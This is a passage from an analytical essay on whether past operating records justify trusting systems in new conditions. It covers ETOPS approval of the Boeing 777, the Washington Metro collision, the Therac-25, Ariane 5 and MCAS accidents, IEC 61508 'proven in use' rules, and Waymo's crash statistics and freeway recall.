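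The record was not the only reason for these expansions. Smaller aircraft could serve routes that could not fill a 747, and manufacturers lobbied for years for permission to use them. In 1987, when they were already asking for 180 minutes, an FAA manager replied that no combination of aircraft and engine had yet reached a million hours. According to a study that the agency had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, there was no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk. The existing limit also assumed still air, so a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, and the diversion could then outlast the fire protection in the hold. The FAA at first resisted releasing the study. In January 1988, three 767s diverted with engine trouble within four days, and in February a new head of the agency told staff to speed up the decision. Commercial pressure probably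 determined the timing of the 180-minute rule, which came out that December, but its terms were set on engineering grounds. It allowed fewer than half as many engine shutdowns as the old limit and required fire protection for the whole diversion.

### A new aircraft without a record

In 1990 Boeing launched the 777, the largest twin-engine aircraft yet, and asked for 180-minute approval from the first day of service. Under the existing system, the 777 would have had to spend its first two years on restricted routes because it had no service record, while competitors with three or four engines faced no such restrictions. Before the launch, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney had lost an order from Qantas because one of its engines hadn't accumulated enough hours.

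Pilots and passenger groups objected. One Air Canada pilot asked why anyone would take a brand-new aircraft to its limits. The head of a passengers' association, a former FAA official, argued that no amount of testing could replace daily use. The FAA had some reason to agree, because two engine makers had already proposed early approval and in both cases the engines had performed worse than expected.

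The agency nevertheless accepted the idea, and FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) allowed the 777 to qualify without the usual service experience. As DeSantis describes them, the conditions had five parts:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems so that faults would not lead to a shutdown.
- It had to design out the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft.
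- It had to prove these solutions in tests, including 3,000 simulated flights for the engine and 1,000 for the whole aircraft.
- Failure rates in the tests had to match those of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to track every relevant problem and fix it before approval, and to report promptly any that appeared later.

The Airbus A320 helped persuade the FAA. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit for 180 minutes, and the rate took more than a year to fall below that limit. But a single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces a rate of 0.14, and the engines shut down only twice in two years. The FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable from the start and that the early rate reflected the small number of hours flown, rather than a need for new engines to mature.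 The statistical reasoning is correct, but the case is weaker as a precedent, because it shows that one new engine was reliable, which people could know only after two years of service.

Boeing's test programme had flown more than 1,600 flights and 3,000 hours by 1995. It included eight three-hour diversions on one engine, as many diversion hours as the 767 had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. The diversions were good evidence about the safeguards, since they showed that the aircraft could fly for a long time on one engine, but the programme provided much poorer evidence about how often engines would stop. Even if no engine had shut down in those 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours, the true rate could have been as high as 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the limit. Boeing argued that the number of flights mattered more than the hours, because 97% of engine problems appear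 within the first 3,000 cycles of starting and stopping. That makes the tests more informative, but they still provide little evidence about faults that develop with age.

European regulators were more cautious. They were willing to grant 120 minutes at entry into service but required operating experience before granting 180. DeSantis gives the requirement as 20,000 engine-hours for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines and 50,000 for General Electric's GE90. Norris, in *Flight International* shortly before the American decision, gives the same figure for the GE90. Six aircraft would take about a year to accumulate 50,000 engine-hours.

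Those hours would not have settled the question statistically either. An engine exactly at the limit would be expected to stop once in 50,000 hours, and one that stopped twice as often would still have about a 14% chance of not stopping at all in that time. The European condition is more useful for giving unexpected faults time to appear while the aircraft stays closer to an airport. It also required more of the GE90, the only one of the three not developed from an existing engine.

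The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version in May 1995. United Airlines, the first customer, voluntarily kept to 120 minutes for the first few months because its pilots' union was still uneasy. The GE90 had to wait until General Electric finished its own 1,000-cycle test, which FlightGlobal's *General Electric Aircraft Engines* describes as delayed. The American conditions could therefore delay an aircraft's approval even though they didn't require service experience.

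In March 2003, a failed bearing caused an engine on a United 777 to lose oil over the Pacific, and the crew shut it down. The aircraft flew for 177 minutes on the other engine and landed safely in Hawaii. Ten years later, DeSantis judged that no ETOPS flight had ever been lost to a danger that the rules were meant to address. That judgment depends on which dangers are counted. In 2008, a British Airways 777 lost thrust just before landing in London because ice had blocked the fuel supply to both engines. Everyone survived. DeSantis excludes the accident because it happened during landing, but one cause affected both engines, and the problem appeared after the type had been in service for more than twelve years.

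### Downer's argument about stable designs

The sociologist John Downer offers an explanation of how airliners became so safe even though nobody can test for such low failure rates. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models never reproduce the world perfectly. He sets out the reasoning in a shorter essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

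To show that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything that is likely to happen to it in 10,000 hours. Each time that number grows tenfold, they also have to understand events that are ten times rarer. Airliners' critical systems now seem to go more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. Downer thinks that at that level, the tests will always have missed some important combination of circumstances. He calls the resulting crashes "rational accidents" because engineers had good reason to hold the beliefs that led to them.

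On his account, the industry overcame this by learning from its failures. It investigated accidents and near misses at great expense, corrected what it found, and kept the basic design of the airliner much the same for decades, so that the lessons from one model still applied to the next. This meant delaying or giving up new materials and technologies that seemed better in theory. The argument goes further than the statistical one because it explains how a new model can deserve confidence before it has carried a passenger, since most of its record comes from earlier models with much the same design.

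The 777 is less of a counterexample than it first appears. The FAA approved this new aircraft, which had exceptionally powerful engines, on design and test evidence, and it did well, but much of that evidence came from experience with older aircraft. Boeing had to find out what had stopped engines in the past and prevent it from happening again, and two of the three engine types were developments of existing ones. This fits Downer's view fairly well, as does the accident in London, whose cause lay outside what the tests had covered.

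Boeing's next entirely new airliner, the 787, was also designed from the beginning for ETOPS, but it used large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed seriously within days of each other, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded every 787, their first grounding of an airliner model since 1979. DeSantis concludes that regulators should apply principles like those of ETOPS to any new technology on an aircraft.

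Two aircraft are too few to prove the theory, which is also easy to fit to the facts afterwards. People can attribute a new model's success to its resemblance to earlier models and its failure to whatever was new. Downer accepts that nobody can perfectly define a "light modification" of an old design, a problem that had fatal consequences with the Boeing 737 MAX. The theory is most useful when somebody commits beforehand to a judgement about how new a design is, as the European regulators did when they asked for two and a half times as much experience from the GE90.

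### Losing authority and getting it back: Washington Metro

Washington's metro opened in 1976 with trains that ran automatically between stations, while an operator in the cab worked the doors and watched the line. On 22 June 2009, a train under automatic control hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collision to the equipment that detects trains. Metro used track circuits, which send a signal through a section of rail and treat the section as occupied when a train interrupts the signal. Stray oscillations in one circuit's electronics had imitated the signal of an empty track, so the system failed to detect the stationary train and kept signaling the one behind it to proceed. The part of the system that drove the moving train carried out these commands correctly.

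The circuit had been faulty since workers replaced a component five days earlier. Other trains crossed it safely because they were moving fast enough to roll through to the next section, until one train stopped entirely within the faulty section. A count of safe journeys would not have revealed the problem during those five days. Metro had an earlier warning in 2005, when alert operators braked in time to prevent collisions after a similar fault near Rosslyn station. Its engineers then devised a test that could find such faults, but the maintenance crews did not use it routinely.

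After the collision, Metro had its operators drive by hand. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't remove the cause, because the signals that limited a manual driver's speed came from the same track circuits. A driver watching the line may notice a train that the circuits have missed, though in 2009 the operator applied the emergency brake too late. Manual driving also has risks, and operators sometimes passed red signals.

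The Safety Board's recommendations dealt mainly with detection. It wanted Metro to remove the vulnerable electronics, test its circuits properly and install a continuous check that would raise an alarm when the system stopped detecting a train. It did not ask for a fixed number of failure-free hours. That makes sense when investigators know what went wrong, because evidence that the cause has gone is more useful than another long failure-free record that might hide it. Metro also needed the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, its independent regulator since 2019, which reviewed Metro's testing, procedures and training. Metro ran trains automatically without passengers before returning the Red Line to automatic operation in December 2024. The other lines followed in 2025.

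Some faults since then have been minor and easy to see, such as trains stopping past the end of the platform. Metro can measure these within months and correct them. Undetected trains are much rarer, so the first years of renewed service can provide little evidence about them. The continuous check on the track circuits should provide better evidence, because it can register when a train disappears from detection even if no collision follows.

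## Records from earlier versions and removed safeguards

Downer's explanation of why airliners are safe depends on new models being much like old ones. Many claims for new authority rest on the same assumption on a smaller scale. A program's years of good service seem to carry over when engineers copy it into a new machine or give it more control in the old one, but that record also depended on the equipment around the code, the conditions it met and how much it was able to do. Accident investigations show what can happen when one of these changes. The Therac-25 radiation machine lacked its predecessors' interlocks, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a faster path than its predecessor, and the MCAS software gained more power over an airliner's tail.

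### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

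The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 could work safely without their computers, which were added for convenience. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and gave much of their job to software. A single programmer developed that software from the Therac-6 program, which dated from 1972, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

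Two of the overdoses happened because an operator typed quickly:

1. The operator entered "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen.
3. The program looked for corrections only while it set the first magnet. It missed this one and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
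4. A separate part of the program did read the correction, and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors measuring the dose. In the first of these accidents, in Tyler, Texas, the machine stopped and displayed a dose of 6 units out of 202. The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine irradiated the patient again.

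The Therac-20 had the same fault. The University of Chicago used one to train students, and its physicist, Frank Borger, had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class began. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. After hearing about the Texas accidents, Borger experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the error. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

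The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected both its software and its interlocks, just as the invoice program's payments could reflect the work of both the program and the clerk. Anyone judging whether the software was safe without the interlocks needed to count the blown fuses, since each one marked an error that the hardware had caught.

The Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six known patients. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

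| Date | Place | Estimated dose, in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
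| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The last accident had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on at full power with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient. Nobody has established which faults caused the first three overdoses.

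AECL relied on past use in its safety analysis of March 1983, where it left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, including testing "under field conditions on teletherapy units". It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, a 1995 account of the accidents, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would only have ruled out overdose rates above about one in 10,000.

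The record of older machines also helped with the regulator, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers sell this kind of equipment if they could show it was "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. It is harder to say how much any of this influenced the decision to leave out the interlocks. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's management, and they mention that companies were also starting to think hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense.

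After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It told hospitals that its repair had made the Therac-25 at least 100,000 times safer by one measure. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim to explain why they hadn't suspected an overdose in their first injured patient. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not agree to do so until February 1987, after the sixth overdose. That month, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the FDA made the new hardware interlocks a condition of the repair plan.

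Even then, AECL's next safety analysis used a single failure rate for every kind of software error and justified that rate by citing the past performance of the Therac-25's software. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

### The same code on a faster rocket

The first Ariane 5, Europe's new satellite launcher, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The software in its guidance unit, the inertial reference system, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the accident to a part of that software that served no purpose after liftoff.

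The alignment software aligned the rocket's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could stop a countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The engineers kept it anyway "for commonality reasons", which the inquiry board took to mean that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Unneeded old code also caused trouble at the trading firm Knight Capital, which accidentally reactivated some.

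The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The computer then converted this from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded that limit. The programmers had written no protection for this case, so the error shut the computer down.

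The rocket had a backup unit with the same hardware and software, measuring the same movements, and it had failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second earlier. The designers had planned only for random component failures, for which shutting down the faulty unit and switching to an identical one is reasonable. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

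The missing protection was a deliberate choice based on an earlier analysis. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They left three of them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that these three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. For horizontal speed this was true on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against a trajectory. The project's partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

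The track record probably had more influence on what the engineers left unchanged and untested. In 1992 they decided to leave the real guidance units out of the full flight simulations, partly because they thought the units should count as fully qualified by their own equipment tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their arguments as technically valid, but warned that it was risky to assume that such tests, or "previous use on Ariane 4", had validated the unit. The board's simulations with the new trajectory faithfully reproduced the failure.

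However many flights Ariane 4 completed successfully, they could not have revealed the problem with the conversion at higher speeds, because the value being converted never came near the limit on that rocket's path. The code was the same, so a strict check on software versions would have passed it.

### More power over an airliner's tail

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The position of its engines tended to make the nose rise too far in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

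At first MCAS could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and only at high speed. During development Boeing raised this to about 2.5 degrees and extended the function to low speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. When the pilots used the switches on their controls to move the tail back, the software reset itself and pushed the nose down again if the sensor still gave a false reading. Two uncorrected activations would move the tail by 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the original design. If the pilots only partly corrected each movement, the uncorrected parts would add up. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands.

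On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in very similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing assessed the danger of an MCAS malfunction partly through simulator tests. Under the certification rules, a failure that takes pilots ten seconds or more to counter may count as "catastrophic", and the design then needs specific safeguards. Boeing decided that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the milder "major" category. Boeing did not redo its safety assessments after it changed the software and increased how far it could move the tail, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing also had not told the FAA about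 the early simulator trials.

A panel of international regulators later found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted (Reuters, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet antistall system*). Reviewers who see a change only in pieces can easily miss that the system as a whole has become more dangerous.

Track records played little part in this. MCAS had never flown on an earlier passenger 737, so the family's half century of flights provided no record of it. Boeing carried over its earlier analysis of a weaker version and an assumption about how fast pilots react. The family's history may have helped indirectly, because regulators have less reason to look closely at something familiar. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that congressional investigators found Boeing had presented MCAS as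 a modification of an existing system instead of a new one.

Even a good record for the 0.6-degree version would have been poor evidence that the 2.5-degree version was safe. The sensor would presumably have failed just as often in both, but a failure could do much more harm in the second, just as the invoice program's errors do more harm on larger bills.

### What "proven in use" allows

Industrial safety engineers have tried to specify when a record from one application may be used in another. IEC 61508, the standard mentioned in the first section, accepts a component as "proven in use" only if its previous conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* explains that if the conditions differ in any way, the claim also needs analysis and testing. A rule like this would have caught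 the Ariane 5 problem if somebody had listed the trajectory among the conditions.

The approach works best for simple equipment. Cristal Standards (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends it for mature, stable components such as relays and valves, which fail in ways people already understand. A relay wears out, so its failure rate in one factory is a fair guide to its rate in a similar one. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives an input it cannot handle, and a slightly different factory may supply that input on the first day.

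For software, an annex to the standard gives guidelines for using operating history as statistical evidence. To support a claim at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels with 95% confidence, a continuously running function needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. Each higher level needs ten times as many hours, so the highest needs about 300 million.

Suppose a company has logs showing about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at the third level, which requires 30 million. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the logs would still not justify this use. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so the whole sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown counts as one trial. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The logs therefore cover few of the possible sequences, once each, and the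 new application would have to produce exactly those sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that in practice.

Even restarting the computer may not begin a fresh trial, because something left over from one run can affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to generate random numbers from its contents. They report a story that a programmer once tidied up this memory and stopped the random-number generator from working properly.

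Engineers who work with the standard also doubt it. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reported that the German national committee considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate for software. Most of those involved thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the necessary quality, even for the second level.

Loebl (2013) recalls in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that, from 2008 to 2010, US nuclear regulators wanted advice on a company that proposed to use its software in new power reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years is about 438,000 hours for one installation. That would be just enough for the lowest safety integrity level if the software had run continuously, somebody had noticed every failure, and the new reactors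 supplied the same inputs as the old ones. More installations would add hours, but they would not show that somebody had noticed every failure or that the inputs would be the same.

The standard's rules seem to require the right information about software, but an honest applicant can seldom supply it from operating history alone. The history is still useful alongside an examination of the design, which can show whether a difference between the old and new conditions affects how the code behaves.

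### Is old code safer than new code?

The best argument for reusing software is that people have already removed many of its faults. Every new program contains mistakes, and people find them by using it. The program in Butler and Finelli's example became far more reliable after programmers had fixed only six bugs. An engineer who replaces such a program with a new one loses those fixes and introduces new mistakes.

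A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument for reusing an old program can be, even when the job changes. Suppose every new program starts with 100 faults, and any one job will eventually trigger 90 of them. After years in its first job, the old program has had those 90 fixed and has ten left. It then moves to a second job that also triggers 90% of faults, independently of the first. About nine of the old program's faults matter in the new job, compared with 90 in a newly written program.

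The owner of an old program that has run for years without trouble may expect it to have no faults. Even nine faults could be far too many if the company also plans to remove the safeguards. AECL needed to know whether its software was good enough to replace an interlock, and software can be better than a newly written program without meeting that standard.

The argument also assumes that faults get fixed through use, which happens only if someone recognises that the software caused the failure. Students in Chicago repeatedly triggered the Therac-20's fault, but it stayed in the program because the blown fuses looked like an electrical problem. Other faults never appear in use. Someone replying on the same mailing list asked why a thousand years of operation should count for more than an hour if the old conditions never trigger a fatal flaw.

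Moving a program to a new system can also create faults that it didn't have before. Ariane 4's alignment function met a real need and stayed within its limits, and it became dangerous only when it was reused on Ariane 5. Programmers writing new software for Ariane 5 would have made mistakes of their own, but they would have had no reason to keep an alignment function running after lift-off.

In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) concludes from cases like these that safety is a quality of the whole system, never of the software alone. Leveson rejects the belief, also found in some government standards, that reused software is safer, and had suggested in 1995 that rewriting a program to simplify it may often be the better choice. However, the argument draws on accident reports, which naturally cover reuse that went wrong, and includes no comparison of fault counts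 in old and new code. Leveson also writes that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, but the two Therac-25 faults that investigators identified were programming errors of the kind that long use can remove.

Old code probably deserves more trust than new code of similar quality, as long as its job and safeguards stay much the same. When they change, engineers can keep the old program and retest it under the new conditions. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. This would have kept nearly all the tested code and tested it on the ground against the new trajectory. The same approach suits an AI agent whose vendor has just updated the underlying model.

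AECL could similarly have put the software in charge of the Therac-25, left the interlocks in place, and recorded every time they tripped. A long period without trips would have been evidence about the software itself, though it would not have ruled out very rare errors. At a hospital where operators edited prescriptions as the Chicago students did, AECL might have learned within a week that it still needed the interlocks.

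## New operating conditions: driverless taxis

A driverless taxi service grows mainly by adding streets, then cities, freeways and airports to its operating domain, and each addition can send the cars into conditions that their record doesn't cover. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded furthest in the United States. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. But much of its trouble with regulators has come from incidents in which nobody was hurt, which injury counts leave out.

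### How California grants permission

The *Order to Adopt* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to give the department a written description of its operating domain, including where its cars will drive and the weather, traffic and types of road they can't handle. The company must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside this domain, and explain what they will do if conditions change during a trip. A car that runs into thick fog might, for example, pull out of the traffic lanes and stop.

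At first, companies could offer paid rides only under narrow conditions. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2022), in February 2022 General Motors' driverless car company Cruise could carry paying passengers on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could carry them in parts of San Francisco and neighbouring San Mateo County at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither company could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, and both still needed a safety driver in the car.

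The DMV decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry passengers and charge for it. The CPUC issues four types of permit, and each requires a matching DMV permit.

| CPUC permit | DMV permit required | Safety driver in the car | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
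| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the required test mileage for ordinary cars. A company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. To change the terms of an existing permit, it must update the safety case and drive 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operating domain.

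These distances are too short to show that a car drives as well as a person. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo serves, so an average driver has roughly a five-in-six chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The required mileage is a formal condition that gives problems some time to appear. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case and from events more common than injury crashes, such as hard braking and stuck cars, which companies must now report.

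### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's service has spread quickly. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) also announced rides to San Antonio's airport. The company goes back to an earlier stage when it enters a new country. Its German service will begin with specialist drivers at the wheel while it maps the streets (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

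Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta). The comparison includes every crash of a given severity, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences up to June 2026. The intervals are calculated with a standard method for rare events, taking the human rates as exact.

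| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The advantage varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. The advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

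The human baseline needs several adjustments. People often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo must report even a scrape. In 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. The comparison therefore focuses on crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag. The baseline uses police crash reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary widely by location, with human drivers having 6.7 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses and about two in Phoenix.

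For the "any injury" figure, Waymo also raises the human crash rate by nearly half to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Even if people reported every injury crash, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo wrote the comparison itself, using a method from papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). That paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but its lead author works for Waymo. Outsiders can download the crash data and repeat the calculations, though they have to trust Waymo's mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other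 companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by not using mileage. It compares the mix of crashes among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If the cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections, such crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total. The results agree in direction with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

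Another criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the figures might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so the choice of vehicle makes little difference. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

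The comparison also pools every version of Waymo's software since its driverless service began. This makes the totals larger, but they describe a series of systems rather than the one now on the road. Newer versions contribute most of the miles because the fleet has grown. The newest vehicle, the Ojai, has a sixth-generation driving system and will have contributed few of those miles. About 300 Ojais were in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

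None of these objections comes close to explaining an 82% reduction. The mileage is enough to settle the question for injuries, including serious ones, on surface streets in the five areas.

Waymo's mileage is still too small to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In the RAND calculation, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Even with only one death, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. Waymo would need about 435 million miles with no further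 deaths to rule out a rate above the human one, and more after each further death, whoever caused it. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two opposing views of how fast driverless taxi services should grow. A neurosurgeon compared driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers stop the trial early and give it to everyone. A critic of the industry replied, in effect, that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. The critic's comparison is weak, since researchers judge a drug by whether more patients die with it than without it. The surgeon's comparison is fairly convincing for the kinds of streets where the cars have already driven. But a trial's results apply to patients like those who took part, and Waymo says its data include no appreciable snowfall. It now operates in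 Denver, where it snows regularly.

Waymo uses its own tests and safety case to decide whether a new city or software version is safe enough. It doesn't claim that the crash comparison shows this, and treats the comparison as a later check on whether its process works. On this view, a good record is evidence of the company's good judgement as well as the safety of its cars, and that judgement can carry over to a city with different streets. Freeways have been the hardest test of it so far.

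### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its crash comparison still excludes freeways because the cars have driven too few miles on them, so the public record provided almost no direct evidence for this expansion.

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in the Bay Area on one day in May. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes cars passing ramp-closure signs, cones and flashing lights. According to Waymo's recall filing, the software either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

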